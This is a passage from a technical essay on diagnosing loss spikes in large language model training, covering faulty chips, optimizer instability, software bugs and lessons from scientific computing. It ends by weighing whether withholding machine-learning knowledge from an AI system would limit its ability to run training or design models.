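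The last layer is a good place to start testing precision, with another layer as the control described earlier. An engineer can also run a check without any training by loading a checkpoint from just before the failure, computing the last layer's logits in both formats from the same inputs, and comparing the probabilities. If the probabilities barely differ, rounding of the output logits is an unlikely cause.

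Checkpoints can also supply measurements missing from the logs. They contain *v* for every weight, so computing gradients on one batch, without updating the model, gives the second-moment ratio for each layer. The largest attention logit and the average output logit require only a forward pass. These measurements are more informative than the overall gradient norm, which can hide a large change in a small layer.

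The order of events matters most. If the early layers' gradients or the logits were changing before the spike, that supports an optimizer cause. If both were normal one step before and a single gradient entry then became a million times too large, a chip error or an overflow in the code is more likely.

### Reproducing the failure in a small model

Small models take little enough compute to train that engineers can change one setting at a time and repeat each run with several seeds. Raising the learning rate in these models causes instabilities that would otherwise appear only in larger ones. If the same failure appears on different, healthy machines, it can occur without a hardware fault.

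A small model that trains without trouble proves much less, though. MIST had no spikes with fewer than ten layers, and spikes became more likely as the model got deeper. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues also found that adding layers made models more sensitive to the learning rate than widening them did. Some of Chen and colleagues' models failed only after training far past the usual amount, and shorter runs ended before the damage appeared. A small test should therefore keep as much of the original depth, number format and optimizer settings as possible, and run long enough for late failures to appear.

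It should also keep the same architecture. *KiteNorm* adds a penalty to stabilize its own architecture, but the same penalty made training clearly less stable in a standard 12-layer model.

Even when a small model closely matches the large run, it shows only that the training recipe can fail in a certain way. Evidence that the large run failed that way has to come from its own logs. The case is strongest when the same warning signs appear in the same order in both runs and the same change removes the spike in both.

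### The 104-billion-parameter runs before BLOOM

BigScience, the research collaboration that built BLOOM, first tried to train a 104-billion-parameter model in FP16, but the loss kept diverging. Before the final 176-billion-parameter run, the engineers switched to BF16, cleaned the data and added a normalization layer after the embedding. That run was stable, even though larger models are usually harder to train.

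Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues credit the switch to BF16, noting that all the FP16 runs diverged and that training was stable only after the switch. But each of the other changes could also have helped. Repetitive or corrupted text can trigger spikes, and the new normalization layer acted near the start of the model, where both they and Molybog's group later found instability in other models.

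To separate the effects of the three changes, engineers could undo one at a time and see whether the instability returns. But if two of the changes are each enough on their own, undoing either one would leave training stable and make both look unnecessary. Testing every combination takes eight runs, which is practical for a small model but not for one with 176 billion parameters. Making all three changes together was a sensible way to get BLOOM trained, but engineers couldn't tell from its success which of them the next model would need.

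## Who can make the diagnosis: engineers, guides, tools and AI systems

Diagnosing a loss spike takes knowledge of chips, distributed software, number formats and optimizers, and few engineers know all of these well. In Y Combinator's *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws, Compute, and the Future* (2025), Nick Joseph, who leads pre-training at Anthropic, calls it "surprisingly hard" to "own that whole stack", meaning to understand both how a model should learn and how bytes should move between machines. He thinks very few people can do it.

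In Anthropic's early days, a small team covered many of these layers. It wrote its own distributed training software and profilers (tools that measure where a program spends its time) for jobs on many machines, and worked out how its cloud provider had laid out the data centre. As the team grew, people specialized in areas such as attention or parallelism. Specialists improve their own part more, but fewer people understand the whole system.

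Specialization is a disadvantage when causes interact, as Adam and BF16 rounding did in the failure Chen and colleagues studied. A specialist in either one could have fixed the failure without noticing that the other contributed to it.

According to Summify's *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws, Compute, and the Future*, a machine-written summary of the interview, Joseph also said that broken GPUs and other data-centre components can be very hard to debug, and that one hardware fault or subtle bug can derail months of training. The summary ranks practical engineering above theoretical knowledge of machine learning for this work, but a software paraphrase is weak evidence of how Joseph himself would rank them.

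OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team also relied on both kinds of knowledge. Its systems and machine-learning staff started working closely together six to nine months before the run, according to Deciphr AI's notes on the recorded conversation, and this work shaped both the model's architecture and the systems. Quotations in Lockwood's notes, *GPT 4.5*, show that the team built monitoring to distinguish between hardware faults, corruption, machine-learning bugs and race conditions.

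Even with that monitoring, one engineer compared judging the run's health to "reading tea leaves". About half the time, something that looked very bad turned out to be fine. The engineer who gave that figure thought fewer false alarms would mean the team wasn't looking closely enough. The arithmetic supports this view, because if a check pauses the cluster for 30 minutes and a missed fault wastes a day, checking saves time on average whenever the chance of a real fault is above 30/1,440, or about 2%.

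The team also saw far more hardware failures early in the run, when the chip generation was new, than later. On a new cluster, an engineer should therefore start with a higher probability of a hardware fault than the 5% calculated earlier. But optimizer spikes are also more common early in training, so the two effects partly cancel.

This testimony comes from only two companies, and neither gave figures for how often each cause was responsible. ByteDance's published counts are better evidence on that. The exact wording is also uncertain because software transcribed both conversations. In one passage, Lockwood corrected "test laws" to "test loss".

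### How much is written down

Meta published the logbook its engineers kept while training the language model OPT-175B on about 1,000 GPUs. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) reports that in two months they restarted the job by hand 35 times and replaced more than 100 machines. BigScience also published its notes on the failed 104-billion-parameter runs that preceded BLOOM.

A logbook is useful because it includes failed attempts. It is harder to use as instructions, since each decision depended on the state of one run.

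Stas Bekman, who took part in training BLOOM, collected loss curves from real runs into a guide, *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024). The guide sorts spikes by whether the loss recovers quickly, slowly or not fully. Bekman and Foreman warn that most of their explanations are "educated guesses".

Bekman and Foreman usually blame loss spikes on a patch of bad data. Yet they also write that an engineer who reads the batch before a spike will probably find nothing unusual, because the trouble often starts many steps earlier. Reading a batch may not be practical either. They compare a large one to a book, but a Mellum 2 batch of 33.6 million tokens is closer to 250 novels. If engineers rarely find bad text, they can't easily know that it caused the spike, and Bekman and Foreman suggest no test that would settle it. They don't discuss faulty chips as a cause of spikes.

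Logging the loss separately for each kind of training data can also help with diagnosis. IDEFICS-80B trained on two kinds, and its engineers plotted a loss curve for each. Some spikes appeared in both curves and others in only one. If both curves rise on the same step, a bad batch from one dataset can't be the whole explanation, because it would affect the other dataset's loss only after it had changed the weights.

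Crusoe's instructions are more exact about hardware. For the log search described earlier, Kambli gives customers the commands to run and two error codes to look for, 12021 and 12023. Finding both codes on the same link is a stronger sign of trouble than finding one.

Kambli doesn't explain how to make the repeat runs on the suspect machine deterministic or how large a difference indicates a fault, so a customer could easily report a good machine as faulty. The last step is a support ticket, which leaves the final decision to Crusoe's staff.

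Foreman teaches a course at Argonne National Laboratory for people who know HPC but may be new to training language models. He divides failures into transient ones, where a retry succeeds, and systemic ones, where a retry reproduces the problem. A chip with an intermittent fault doesn't fit either category well, because a retry may succeed, as runs 3 and 4 did at ByteDance, while the chip stays in the job and keeps making errors.

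Foreman also tells students that an exact-match test, like the 50-step one Argonne runs after merging code, catches silent corruption, but such a test can miss it. The test can expose a faulty chip only if it runs on that chip, and if the chip makes an error on 1% of steps, 50 steps have about a 40% chance of exposing it.

The table compares the instructions in the two guides and the course. Empty cells are steps for which they give none.

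| Step | Bekman and Foreman | Kambli | Foreman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize the problem | Example curves, without a threshold | Curves that differ between identical runs, or NaN | A crash, or no output for a set time |
| Restart the job | | | Automatic, from the last checkpoint |
| Replay | | Two or three runs on one machine | 50 deterministic steps after a code change |
| Find the faulty machine | | Swap one machine at a time, then search the error logs | Read its name in the log and swap in a spare |
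| Find a bug | | | Bisect recent code changes |
| Test the optimizer | | | Short runs at different learning rates |

None of them gives a rule for which test to run first after a loss spike, so the engineer has to judge which cause is most likely. The ByteDance papers describe the order of tests in more detail, but for the company's own systems.

An 80-billion-parameter run at Argonne shows that a written procedure can also give the wrong answer. In short runs at different learning rates, an optimizer called mano appeared to have the safest range. At full scale it failed first, at step 5, followed by AdamW at step 9 and SophiaG at step 14. In these failures, the gradient norm became infinite one step before the loss did, while the loss was still flat at about 12.9.

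Foreman attributes the failure to BF16 arithmetic in the model's very wide layers, because three different optimizers failed in much the same way. This explanation is reasonable, but the learning rate mattered too. Raising it in proportion to the batch size made the run fail at step 7 instead of step 29. The fix combined gradient clipping with a longer warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually, and the stable run also used a particular parallel layout. Any of these might have been enough. Replaying the run in FP32 with everything else unchanged would test the BF16 explanation more directly.

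Published accounts of the same run can disagree. Foreman's course lists "frequent loss spikes" for BLOOM, whereas Bekman and Foreman report a single spike, from which the run recovered in 200 steps. Bekman's first-hand account is more credible, and the course may be referring to the earlier experiments. An engineer who based a base rate on the wrong account would badly misjudge how unusual a spike is.

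### What software decides without a person

Software already handles most interruptions. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 failures in 54 days, and 99% of the recoveries were automatic, according to Foreman. Some systems also respond to suspicious training results. *K2-V2* describes an automatic rollback, and SDCHunter searches for a faulty GPU.

Argonne's launcher reserves 522 machines for a job that needs 512 and keeps the other 10 as spares. When the job stops, the launcher checks whether it finished, ran out of time, hit a bad machine or got stuck before training began. If the launcher finds a bad machine in the log, it replaces the machine and restarts the job. If two attempts end without a single training step, it stops retrying, because new machines won't fix a wrong setting.

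In May 2026, one of these jobs stopped producing output after step 37. The launcher waited 30 minutes and then killed it. No error message identified a machine, so the launcher replaced the one running rank 0, although there was no evidence that it was faulty, and restarted the job within seconds. The new attempt reached step 296 before its time ran out.

The job recovered, but nobody learned the cause. If all 512 machines were equally suspect, replacing one had a 0.2% chance of removing the faulty one, so the restart probably helped more than the swap. Restarting without finding the cause is good enough for a hang, because engineers can see that the job is running again. After a loss spike, the same approach could leave a faulty chip in the job with no further sign of trouble.

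Another tool, NVIDIA Attribution, tries to find the cause. NVIDIA (2026) uses it to analyse millions of jobs a week across hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and has released the code. The analysis has four stages:

1. The software identifies one attempt at a job, including when it ran and on which machines.
2. It collects the job's logs, messages from the GPU drivers, the scheduler's history, and measurements from the machines and network.
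3. It picks out important events, such as GPU error codes and failed communication, and applies fixed rules to their timing to separate the original fault from its consequences.
4. It returns how the job ended, the type of fault, the affected machines, the other symptoms and the supporting evidence.

In NVIDIA's example, a poor signal on a link between GPUs in one machine leads to communication errors on many ranks. The tool reports the link as the root cause and the other errors as symptoms. An engineer reading the raw logs might have started with whichever rank reported an error. The rules stay fixed unless operators change them, so the same evidence produces the same diagnosis. Other software or an engineer then decides whether to repair a machine or restart the job.

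This is much less helpful for a loss spike. The job may still be running, so there is no failure to explain, and a chip that silently corrupts data produces no error code for the rules to match. An operator could add a rule for a sudden rise in the loss, but that alone wouldn't identify the cause.

The tool also analyses one attempt at a time, whereas ByteDance's engineers came to suspect the hardware by comparing several restarts. Operators can compare the tool's results across jobs themselves. In one large cluster, this revealed repeated faults at particular network ports, but those ports had reported errors.

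### Tests of AI systems

In a test called OpenAI-Proof Q&A, OpenAI asked language models to diagnose 20 research and engineering problems from its own work. Each problem had delayed a major project by at least a day, and some had affected the outcome of large training runs. The model received the code and saved files from the run and had one attempt to explain the cause.

OpenAI reported low scores in its April 2026 system card (a safety and capability report) for GPT-5.5. Of the three models it compared, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest at 5.8%, an average of about 1.2 problems out of 20. OpenAI's own teams had solved all 20, but each problem had taken them more than a day. OpenAI gives no score for people working under the test's conditions.

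OpenAI has since retired the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that some of the problems turned out to be unsolvable under the test conditions, but doesn't give the number. The unsolvable problems probably don't fully explain the low score, since 1.2 correct answers would be half of the solvable problems only if just two or three of the 20 were solvable.

Models have done much better on a test of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments:

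| Test | Task | Result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Explain 20 past problems from code and saved files | 5.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex | Each took a team more than a day |
| Research debugging | Find and resolve 41 past bugs | 50.5% for GPT-5.5, 78.05% for GPT-6 Astra | Each took experienced researchers hours to days |
| NanoGPT | Speed up the training of a small model on one GPU | GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol | The best human solution cuts training time by 72.38% |

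The research debugging score rose by more than 27 percentage points between April and September 2026. Astra's result is equivalent to 32 of 41 bugs, which is still below the level OpenAI associates with high capability. The GPT-5.5 card defines that level as matching a strong mid-career research engineer. GPT-5.5 was less reliable on bugs that would take people longer to find.

Language models may be unusually well suited to finding these bugs. OpenAI notes that many of them require searching through a lot of information but no new infrastructure. A model can read a whole codebase faster than a person can, which should help it find a wrong seed or a missing clipping step. OpenAI also cautions that NanoGPT doesn't show whether a model can run training at the largest scale.

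OpenAI doesn't mention faulty chips in its descriptions of these tests. Its examples for OpenAI-Proof Q&A are lost performance, strange training metrics and subtle mistakes in the code. Even a random sample of real problems might contain very few hardware faults. If hardware caused 5% of such problems, a set of 20 would contain one on average and have a 36% chance of containing none. A model could then get a high score without identifying a hardware fault.

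OpenAI-Proof Q&A also left out the most useful tests for diagnosing a spike. Models had only code and saved files, so they couldn't rerun the same training steps on other machines or swap out a suspect GPU. Human engineers often can't identify the cause from logs alone either. This may be why some of the problems were unsolvable, though OpenAI doesn't give the reason.

The AI agent in *Reactive Optimizers* had more freedom. It could change the optimizer while a small model was training and learn from the results, which is closer to what an engineer does after a spike.

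Researchers could test how well an AI agent diagnoses hardware faults by running training jobs on GPUs with confirmed faults, which ByteDance and Google already have. The agent would need permission to replay steps and swap machines. Some jobs should instead run on healthy hardware with bad data, a software bug or an unstable optimizer. The score should also penalize the agent for removing healthy machines, because otherwise it could get credit for finding every faulty GPU by replacing the whole cluster.

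## Is this skill machine learning or high-performance computing?

Scientists who simulate oceans, weather and fluids on supercomputers have long had to tell faulty hardware from bugs and unstable calculations. Many of their tests are older than large language models. Comparing their work with the diagnosis of loss spikes helps to show which parts of that diagnosis need knowledge of neural networks.

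### What scientific computing already had

Huang and Abraham (1984), in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations*, proposed the kind of checksum that AEGIS now uses on matrix multiplication. They added up the columns as well as the rows, which locates the error. In the earlier example, a faulty chip returned 58 instead of 50, so the second row adds up to 101 instead of 93, and the second column to 80 instead of 72. The wrong entry must be where they cross, and subtracting 8 corrects it. Huang and Abraham warned that rounding could make a healthy processor look faulty, but thought a false alarm was often better than an inaccurate result.

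Other researchers studied iterative solvers, which start with a guess at the solution to a set of equations and improve it step by step. Bronevetsky and de Supinski, in *Soft Error Vulnerability of Iterative Linear Algebra Methods*, found that these solvers often fail to repair their own errors, although later steps might seem able to correct a corrupted guess. According to *Evaluating the Impact of SDC on the GMRES Iterative Solver* (2013), one flipped bit can make some algorithms crash, stop making progress or silently return a wrong answer.

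*The Detection and Correction of Silent Errors in Pipelined Krylov Subspace Methods* (2024) reports that bit flips did the most harm early in the calculation and in the sign or exponent bits. Experiments on language models similarly found the most visible damage early in training and from flips in exponent bits. An engineer could therefore know a good deal about how hardware errors behave without having trained a neural network.

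Ocean modellers also rely on bitwise reproducibility. In *Bitwise reproducibility in ocean models*, jorgeg94 describes moving the model MOM6 to GPUs after working in quantum chemistry. A change was safe if the new code gave exactly the same bits as the old code, so the programmer "didn't have to learn the physics and maths of ocean circulation."

Replaying a run from a checkpoint also helps diagnose errors in ocean simulations. *non-reproducible runs* (aekiss, 2022) describes a repeated ocean and sea-ice simulation that matched the original for more than nine simulated years and then differed. Either run might have gone wrong, or the computer system might have changed between them. A third run, started from a checkpoint shortly before the split, matched the repeat but not the original, so the original had a one-off error. The first visible differences appeared near both poles on the same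 simulated day, which suggested a problem in the sea-ice code or its link to the ocean. The discussion ended without anyone identifying the cause.

aekiss favoured keeping the original data anyway, expecting that the error was tiny and had only moved the simulation onto another, equally plausible path. It took no knowledge of oceans to work out which run was wrong, but it did take some to judge that its data was still usable.

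### How a long time step imitates a fault

A simulation divides time into steps and computes each state from the one before. Suppose a quantity *u* decays at a rate *k*, and the program uses the simplest method, with a time step *h*:

$$u_{n+1} = (1 - hk)\,u_n$$

If *k* is 10 per second and *h* is 0.05 seconds, each step halves *u*, which is roughly right. If *h* is 0.25 seconds, each step multiplies *u* by −1.5, so a starting value of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.4. The real quantity shrinks toward zero while the computed one swings more widely with each step, even though every chip is working correctly. A gradient step in a valley follows the same equation, with the learning rate in place of the time step and the curvature in place of the decay rate.

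Climate modellers also have to tell machine faults from instability. NCAS-CMS's *model failures*, a guide to running a high-resolution climate model, explains that the machine causes some failures and that users can simply restart those jobs. If an ocean current exceeds 20 metres per second, which is a sign of instability, users rerun that part with a time step of 3 minutes instead of 5, then switch back. For instabilities in the atmosphere, they make a small change to the saved state and try again.

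The guide's example log contains a current of 60 million metres per second, a fifth of the speed of light. A flipped exponent bit could produce a number like that too, so you can't identify the cause from the value alone.

A shorter time step doesn't always stop a simulation from crashing. In NCAS-CMS's *Crash in downscaling suite*, a weather simulation kept crashing on one storm. Users tried a 30-second time step, changed the number of processors and searched an input file for NaNs, without success. The same storm crashed the simulation in two different regions, which pointed to bad starting data, and the support team suggested skipping the storm for now. PaLM's engineers similarly skipped batches of text when the training loss spiked.

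Benson, Schmit and Schreiber (2013), in *Silent error detection in numerical time-stepping schemes*, proposed a more systematic approach. Their software computes each step with its main method and again with a cheaper one, and raises an alarm if the gap between the two results suddenly changes. In one test, they changed a single number in a heat-flow calculation by 0.5%. The solution still looked normal, but the gap jumped. After an alarm, engineers would return to a step they trust and repeat the calculation:

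1. If the alarm doesn't come back, the cause was probably a one-off fault.
2. If it comes back with a clearly different result, some component has probably become unreliable.
3. If it comes back with the same result, engineers check whether the stored data is damaged.
4. If the data is sound, they halve the time step, several times if necessary. If the alarm then stops, the original step was too long. If it continues, they suspect hardware or software that fails the same way every time.

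Benson and colleagues only sketched this procedure and didn't test it, but it covers most of the diagnosis of a loss spike. Its last step is less reliable in training, where it means lowering the learning rate instead of shortening the time step. A simulation gets closer to one correct solution as its time step shrinks, but changing the learning rate sends the weights along a different path, and there is no correct path to compare it with. A lower learning rate can also hide the effects of a faulty chip.

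Some simulation software automatically repeats a step at a shorter length when it estimates that the error is too large. *Resiliency in Numerical Algorithm Design for Extreme Scale Simulations* (2020) explains that repeating the step can also correct a one-off bit flip. *Resilience Against Soft Faults through Adaptivity in Spectral Deferred Correction* (Baumann, Götschel and colleagues, 2024) notes that this protection requires no extra computation for one common family of methods. But the software recovers from a faulty chip in the same way as from a step that was too long, so engineers may never learn that the chip made an error. Training software that skips suspicious updates has the same drawback.

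### How the climate test measures natural variation

Climate modellers can't always keep their results bitwise identical. A new compiler or computer changes the rounding, and in a chaotic atmosphere a difference in the last bit soon leads to different weather. Modellers used to check a new machine by simulating about 400 years on it, comparing the results with those from a trusted machine, and asking a senior scientist to judge them.

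Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015), in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model*, replaced this with a statistical test:

1. On a trusted machine, they ran 151 simulations of one year each. The runs differed only in random changes of about 10⁻¹⁴ to the starting temperatures.
2. For each of 120 variables, they calculated the global average over the year.
3. Many variables rise and fall together, so they converted the averages into uncorrelated combinations, called principal components. They measured how much each of the first 50 varied across the 151 runs.
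4. To test a new setup, a user runs three one-year simulations and calculates the same 50 components.
5. The setup fails if at least three components each lie more than two standard deviations from the average in at least two of the three runs.

The last rule keeps false alarms rare. In a healthy run, any one component falls outside two standard deviations about 4.6% of the time, and it does so in at least two of three runs about 0.6% of the time. With 50 independent components, three or more would fail together about 0.35% of the time. Baker and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

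All five changes that should have been harmless passed, including a switch of compiler. Of the 11 changes that should have altered the climate, 10 failed, with 9 to 45 components out of range. The one that passed mainly changed small-scale extremes, which a global yearly average can hide. Results from other supercomputers were less clear. Three of nine narrowly failed, and when the team repeated the test on two of those, some repeats passed and others failed.

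An early version of the test failed decisively on only one supercomputer, Mira. The cause was a bug in the cloud simulation code that appeared only on machines that store the bytes of a number in the opposite order from most others. An engineer who compared Mira with other machines could easily have blamed the hardware. *Finding the Root Causes of Statistical Inconsistency in Community Earth System Model* notes that detecting a difference is only the first step towards finding its cause.

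Even this test depends on knowledge of the climate. Baker and colleagues trusted their 151 reference runs partly because of the "vast experience and intuition" of climate scientists. Engineers could build a similar test for small language models, but they can't train a large one 151 times to find out how often its loss spikes, so they have to judge what is normal from earlier runs.

### Two bugs that looked like one

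OpenAI had a similar problem in a system that doesn't train models. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes crashes in Rockset, a service that searches data for ChatGPT. The program would crash after a function finished normally, while returning to the code that had called it. In some crashes, the return address was empty. In others, the stack pointer, which marks the end of the memory that active functions are using, was off by 8 bytes.

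The engineers assumed all the crashes had one cause. They ruled out hardware because the crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine, and spent days examining a single crash. Then they had ChatGPT write a script that used the program's saved memory snapshots (core dumps) to classify every crash from the previous year.

The crashes fell into two groups. Those with a wrong stack pointer all came from one region and had a clear start date, and the engineers traced them to a single physical machine. Several weeks of stress testing did not reproduce the fault, but the crashes stopped once they removed that machine.

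The crashes with an empty return address occurred in many places, but always while the program was handling an error. The engineers had earlier ruled out the error-handling code because some crashes had occurred where the program wasn't using it, but those crashes had come from the faulty machine.

The remaining cause was a race in GNU libunwind, a widely used library. One of its routines moved the stack pointer before it had finished reading from the memory that this released. If the operating system interrupted the program at that moment, it could overwrite the return address. The vulnerable moment lasted about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, and an interruption came about every 10⁻² seconds, so each error the program handled had a 10⁻⁸ chance of causing a crash. An overloaded machine could handle 10,000 errors a second, which gives

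$$\frac{1}{10^{4} \times 10^{-8}} = 10^{4}\ \text{seconds}$$

between crashes, or just under three hours. The bug was more than 18 years old. It became visible only after OpenAI changed its code so that each interruption overwrote more memory, and then increased the load.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team had the opposite problem, where one bug caused several symptoms. When a run has many spikes, engineers should therefore check whether the spikes fall into groups before looking for one explanation. *K2-Horizon* reports 376 spikes in its largest run, including those on discarded stretches, enough to compare them by machine, data source, learning rate and duration.

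Every crash in Rockset needed an explanation, because a program should never crash. A healthy training run, however, can have many loss spikes, so an engineer has to decide which to investigate.

### The knowledge each step needs

The table sorts the steps of the diagnosis by the main kind of knowledge each needs. Systems engineering covers machines, networks and software. Numerical analysis is the mathematics of rounding, stability and error. Training experience is knowledge of how neural networks behave as they learn. The sorting is a judgement, and several steps need more than one kind of knowledge.

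| Step | Main knowledge | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a spike | Numerical analysis | A median and a threshold work for any noisy measurement |
| Decide whether to continue | Training experience | Spikes that look alike may be harmless or damage the model |
| Save the evidence and roll back | Systems engineering | The job restores saved files and restarts |
| Choose how far to roll back | Training experience | The weights may have been in a bad state well before the spike |
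| Make a replay deterministic | Systems engineering | Engineers fix the kernels, communication and data order |
| Find a faulty machine | Systems engineering | Healthy machines give identical bits, whatever they compute |
| Rerun with different data | Systems engineering | The test changes only which batches the job reads |
| Decide whether to discard data | Training experience | Text with a high loss may still be useful |
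| Find a software bug | Systems engineering | Engineers look for the first difference from a trusted program |
| Find a rounding error | Numerical analysis | Engineers raise the precision of one part at a time |
| Test whether steps are too long | Numerical analysis | The limit follows from the curvature and the update rule |
| Choose warning signs to log | Training experience | Researchers found the useful ones by studying failed runs |
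| Choose a lasting fix | Training experience | It must stop the spikes without making the model worse |

Eight of the 13 steps don't mainly need training experience. This count doesn't mean much, because it depends on how the work is divided, and some steps matter more than others.

Several entries are open to dispute. The formula for detecting a spike is general, but *K2-Horizon* had to fit its rollback thresholds to one particular model's normal loss. Locating a bug is mostly systems engineering, but noticing that there is one may not be, as with SmolLM3, where only the benchmark scores looked wrong.

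Testing whether the optimizer's steps are too long may also require training experience. The maximum stable step length can be calculated from the curvature of the loss, but nobody can measure that curvature in every direction for a model with billions of weights, so someone has to decide which layers to examine first.

### The case for machine learning

The systems steps start only after someone decides that a spike is worth investigating. *K2-Horizon* reports 154 spikes on the path to its final 375B model. If replaying each one took an hour, the replays would occupy the whole cluster for more than six days, mostly for spikes that would have recovered without help. An experienced engineer saves that time by recognizing which spikes are probably harmless.

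Experience also affects how an engineer reads the result of a replay. The earlier estimates of the chance that hardware caused a spike ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on how often the optimizer causes spikes. An engineer with no idea of that rate could run every test correctly and still blame the wrong cause.

The same is true of warning signs. An engineer could log thousands of measurements from a large model. The largest attention logit is worth logging because researchers saw it grow before training failed. Its importance relative to the other measurements isn't obvious from the general theory of stability.

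Argonne's experience with optimizers suggests that even careful tests can mislead. In 1,000-step tests of a 2-billion-parameter model with small batches, Foreman found that Muon reached the lowest loss of four optimizers and SophiaG the highest. In longer runs with batches 128 times as large, Muon diverged after about 1.1 trillion tokens, while SophiaG reached the lowest loss. Someone who knew only the short tests would have chosen the optimizer that later diverged. Batch size and run length both changed, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered.

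Foreman lists optimizer stability among the things engineers have to recheck for each new model. But the list also includes settings for communication between GPUs, so having to relearn something for each run doesn't make it machine learning.

### The case for high-performance computing

Deterministic replay removes most of the need for judgement in diagnosing hardware faults. SDCHunter compares hashes from two groups of machines that should have computed the same thing, and it would work just as well on an ocean simulation as on a training run. Zheng and colleagues used it to deal with 40 incidents at ByteDance.

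They also found that experience can mislead developers, who knew that hardware faults were rare and so suspected the software or the model first. Developers often spent days or weeks on problems that didn't exist, and usually considered hardware only after running out of other explanations. ByteDance now checks the hardware first, which works better because it doesn't depend on a developer's instinct. But one of the signals that starts this check is a loss that falls less than expected, so someone still has to know how much it should fall.

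Much of the optimizer diagnosis is general mathematics too. A plain gradient step follows the same equation as the simplest time step in a simulation, so anyone who has studied unstable simulations already knows why too high a learning rate makes the loss explode. Adam's stability limit is more complicated, but a numerical analyst who had never trained a model could derive it from the update rule in the code with ordinary algebra.

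General theory doesn't answer every question, however. The two explanations of Adam's spikes discussed earlier imply opposite changes to ε, so engineers have to test which one applies to their model.

Knowledge of attention logits is still knowledge of machine learning when an HPC engineer looks it up in a guide, so the skill doesn't become high-performance computing just because much of the training knowledge is public. Public guides can also be wrong. Lockwood soundly advises restoring a checkpoint after a suspicious event and repeating the calculation, but then treats a loss spike that comes back as a sign of silent corruption. That is true only of a chip that repeats its error. As calculated earlier, a spike that returns in a deterministic replay usually makes a hardware fault less likely, so a reader who followed Lockwood's rule could replace healthy machines.

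Judging by what each step requires, finding a hardware fault or a bug seems to be more of an HPC skill, while deciding when to investigate and what to change afterwards seems to be more of a machine-learning skill. A direct test would be to give the same spikes to machine-learning engineers and to HPC engineers, perhaps recruited through Argonne's course, and compare their diagnoses.

### Data, architecture and hyperparameters

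Choosing the data, architecture and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and batch size) is arguably more central to machine learning than diagnosing loss spikes, because these choices determine what a model can learn. Diagnosis protects a run from interruptions and damage, but a run that never spikes can still produce a poor model if the data is poor.

Argonne's runs give some idea of how much these choices matter. On the ARC-Easy test of science questions, a 20-billion-parameter model scored about 69% after 440 billion tokens, already better than two 2-billion-parameter models trained on more text. In another run, the loss fell at each of two changes in the data mixture. That drop is weaker evidence, because the new mixture may have been easier to predict.

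Choosing the training recipe well also leaves an engineer with fewer spikes to diagnose. Filtering out repetitive text removed spikes from Mellum 2's training, and an architecture change stabilized Marin's 32-billion-parameter run.

Systems engineering matters here too. Foreman calls data preparation a distributed-systems problem. He also says that large jobs at Argonne need about 2,000 machines, which pushes the batch size past the point where adding machines speeds up training almost proportionally. The best batch size for learning may therefore use the computer poorly. But an engineer has to know how batch size affects learning to recognize that conflict, so this work still depends more on machine learning than a replay does.

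### An AI system without machine-learning knowledge

A proposal to give an AI system computing knowledge but no machine-learning knowledge presumably aims to make the system useful for engineering while limiting its ability to build better AI. The steps in the table suggest that it could still do much of the work of keeping a large run going. This inference is not tested by ordinary models' high scores on research bugs, because those models had both kinds of knowledge.

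Such a system could restart jobs, set up deterministic replays, find faulty machines and trace bugs to the first wrong result. It could find a rounding error by raising the precision of one module at a time. If it could read the optimizer's code, it might also work out when the steps become too long. It would need only the information that the loss should fall, much as the programmer working on MOM6 needed to know only that the bits should match.

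It would be worse at deciding which spikes to ignore, which data to discard and what to change in the model. But it could make up for some of this with extra computation. *K2-Horizon* got past one stubborn spike just by restarting from an earlier checkpoint. A system that knew nothing about neural networks could follow a simple rule, such as going back one checkpoint further after every three failures.

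After a few dozen spikes, the system could also estimate from the run itself how often the loss recovers and how long recovery takes. An expert could supply the same knowledge in a short instruction, such as "ignore spikes shorter than ten steps." Withholding machine-learning texts would therefore limit the system most at the start of a run and when it worked without an expert.

Designing a new model would be much harder for an AI that lacked machine-learning knowledge. It could try different data mixtures and architectures and measure the results, but it would need far more experiments because it wouldn't know which ones were promising. Withholding machine-learning knowledge might therefore help somewhat if a developer wanted to stop AI systems from designing better models. To stop them from operating large training runs, the developer would also have to withhold knowledge of systems engineering,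 which would make them much less useful for other work on supercomputers.

It isn't clear where to draw the line, either. Numerical analysis includes gradient descent, and statistics includes much of what an engineer needs to interpret a noisy loss curve. Removing both subjects would make the system worse at ordinary scientific computing, but if they stay, it will have much of the theory it needs to diagnose an unstable optimizer.

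To test this, researchers could train two versions of a model, removing text about machine learning from the second version's training data. Both versions would take the diagnosis test proposed earlier, which covers all four causes of loss spikes, with the same budget of GPU time. The researchers would add some runs with only harmless spikes, and record the GPU time used and the quality of the final model.

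The experiment also needs a control, because removing so much text might make the second version worse at everything. Researchers could ask both versions to diagnose similar faults in an ocean simulation. If the second version did equally well there but worse on the training runs, the likely reason would be its missing machine-learning knowledge. In a third condition, researchers could also give the second version a two-page guide to loss spikes, to measure how easily a user could undo the restriction.

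If one version diagnosed 80% of cases correctly and the other 60%, researchers would need about 80 cases per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To compare the versions separately on each of the four causes and on harmless spikes, they would need about 400 per version. Training small models would keep this many runs affordable, but it would leave out problems that appear only in large runs.

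If the inference from the table is right, the two versions should do about equally well on faulty GPUs and most software bugs. The restricted version should waste more GPU time on harmless spikes and choose worse fixes for unstable optimizers. If the restricted version also did much worse on faulty GPUs, that would suggest that finding faulty GPUs depends more on machine-learning knowledge than the success of replay suggests.
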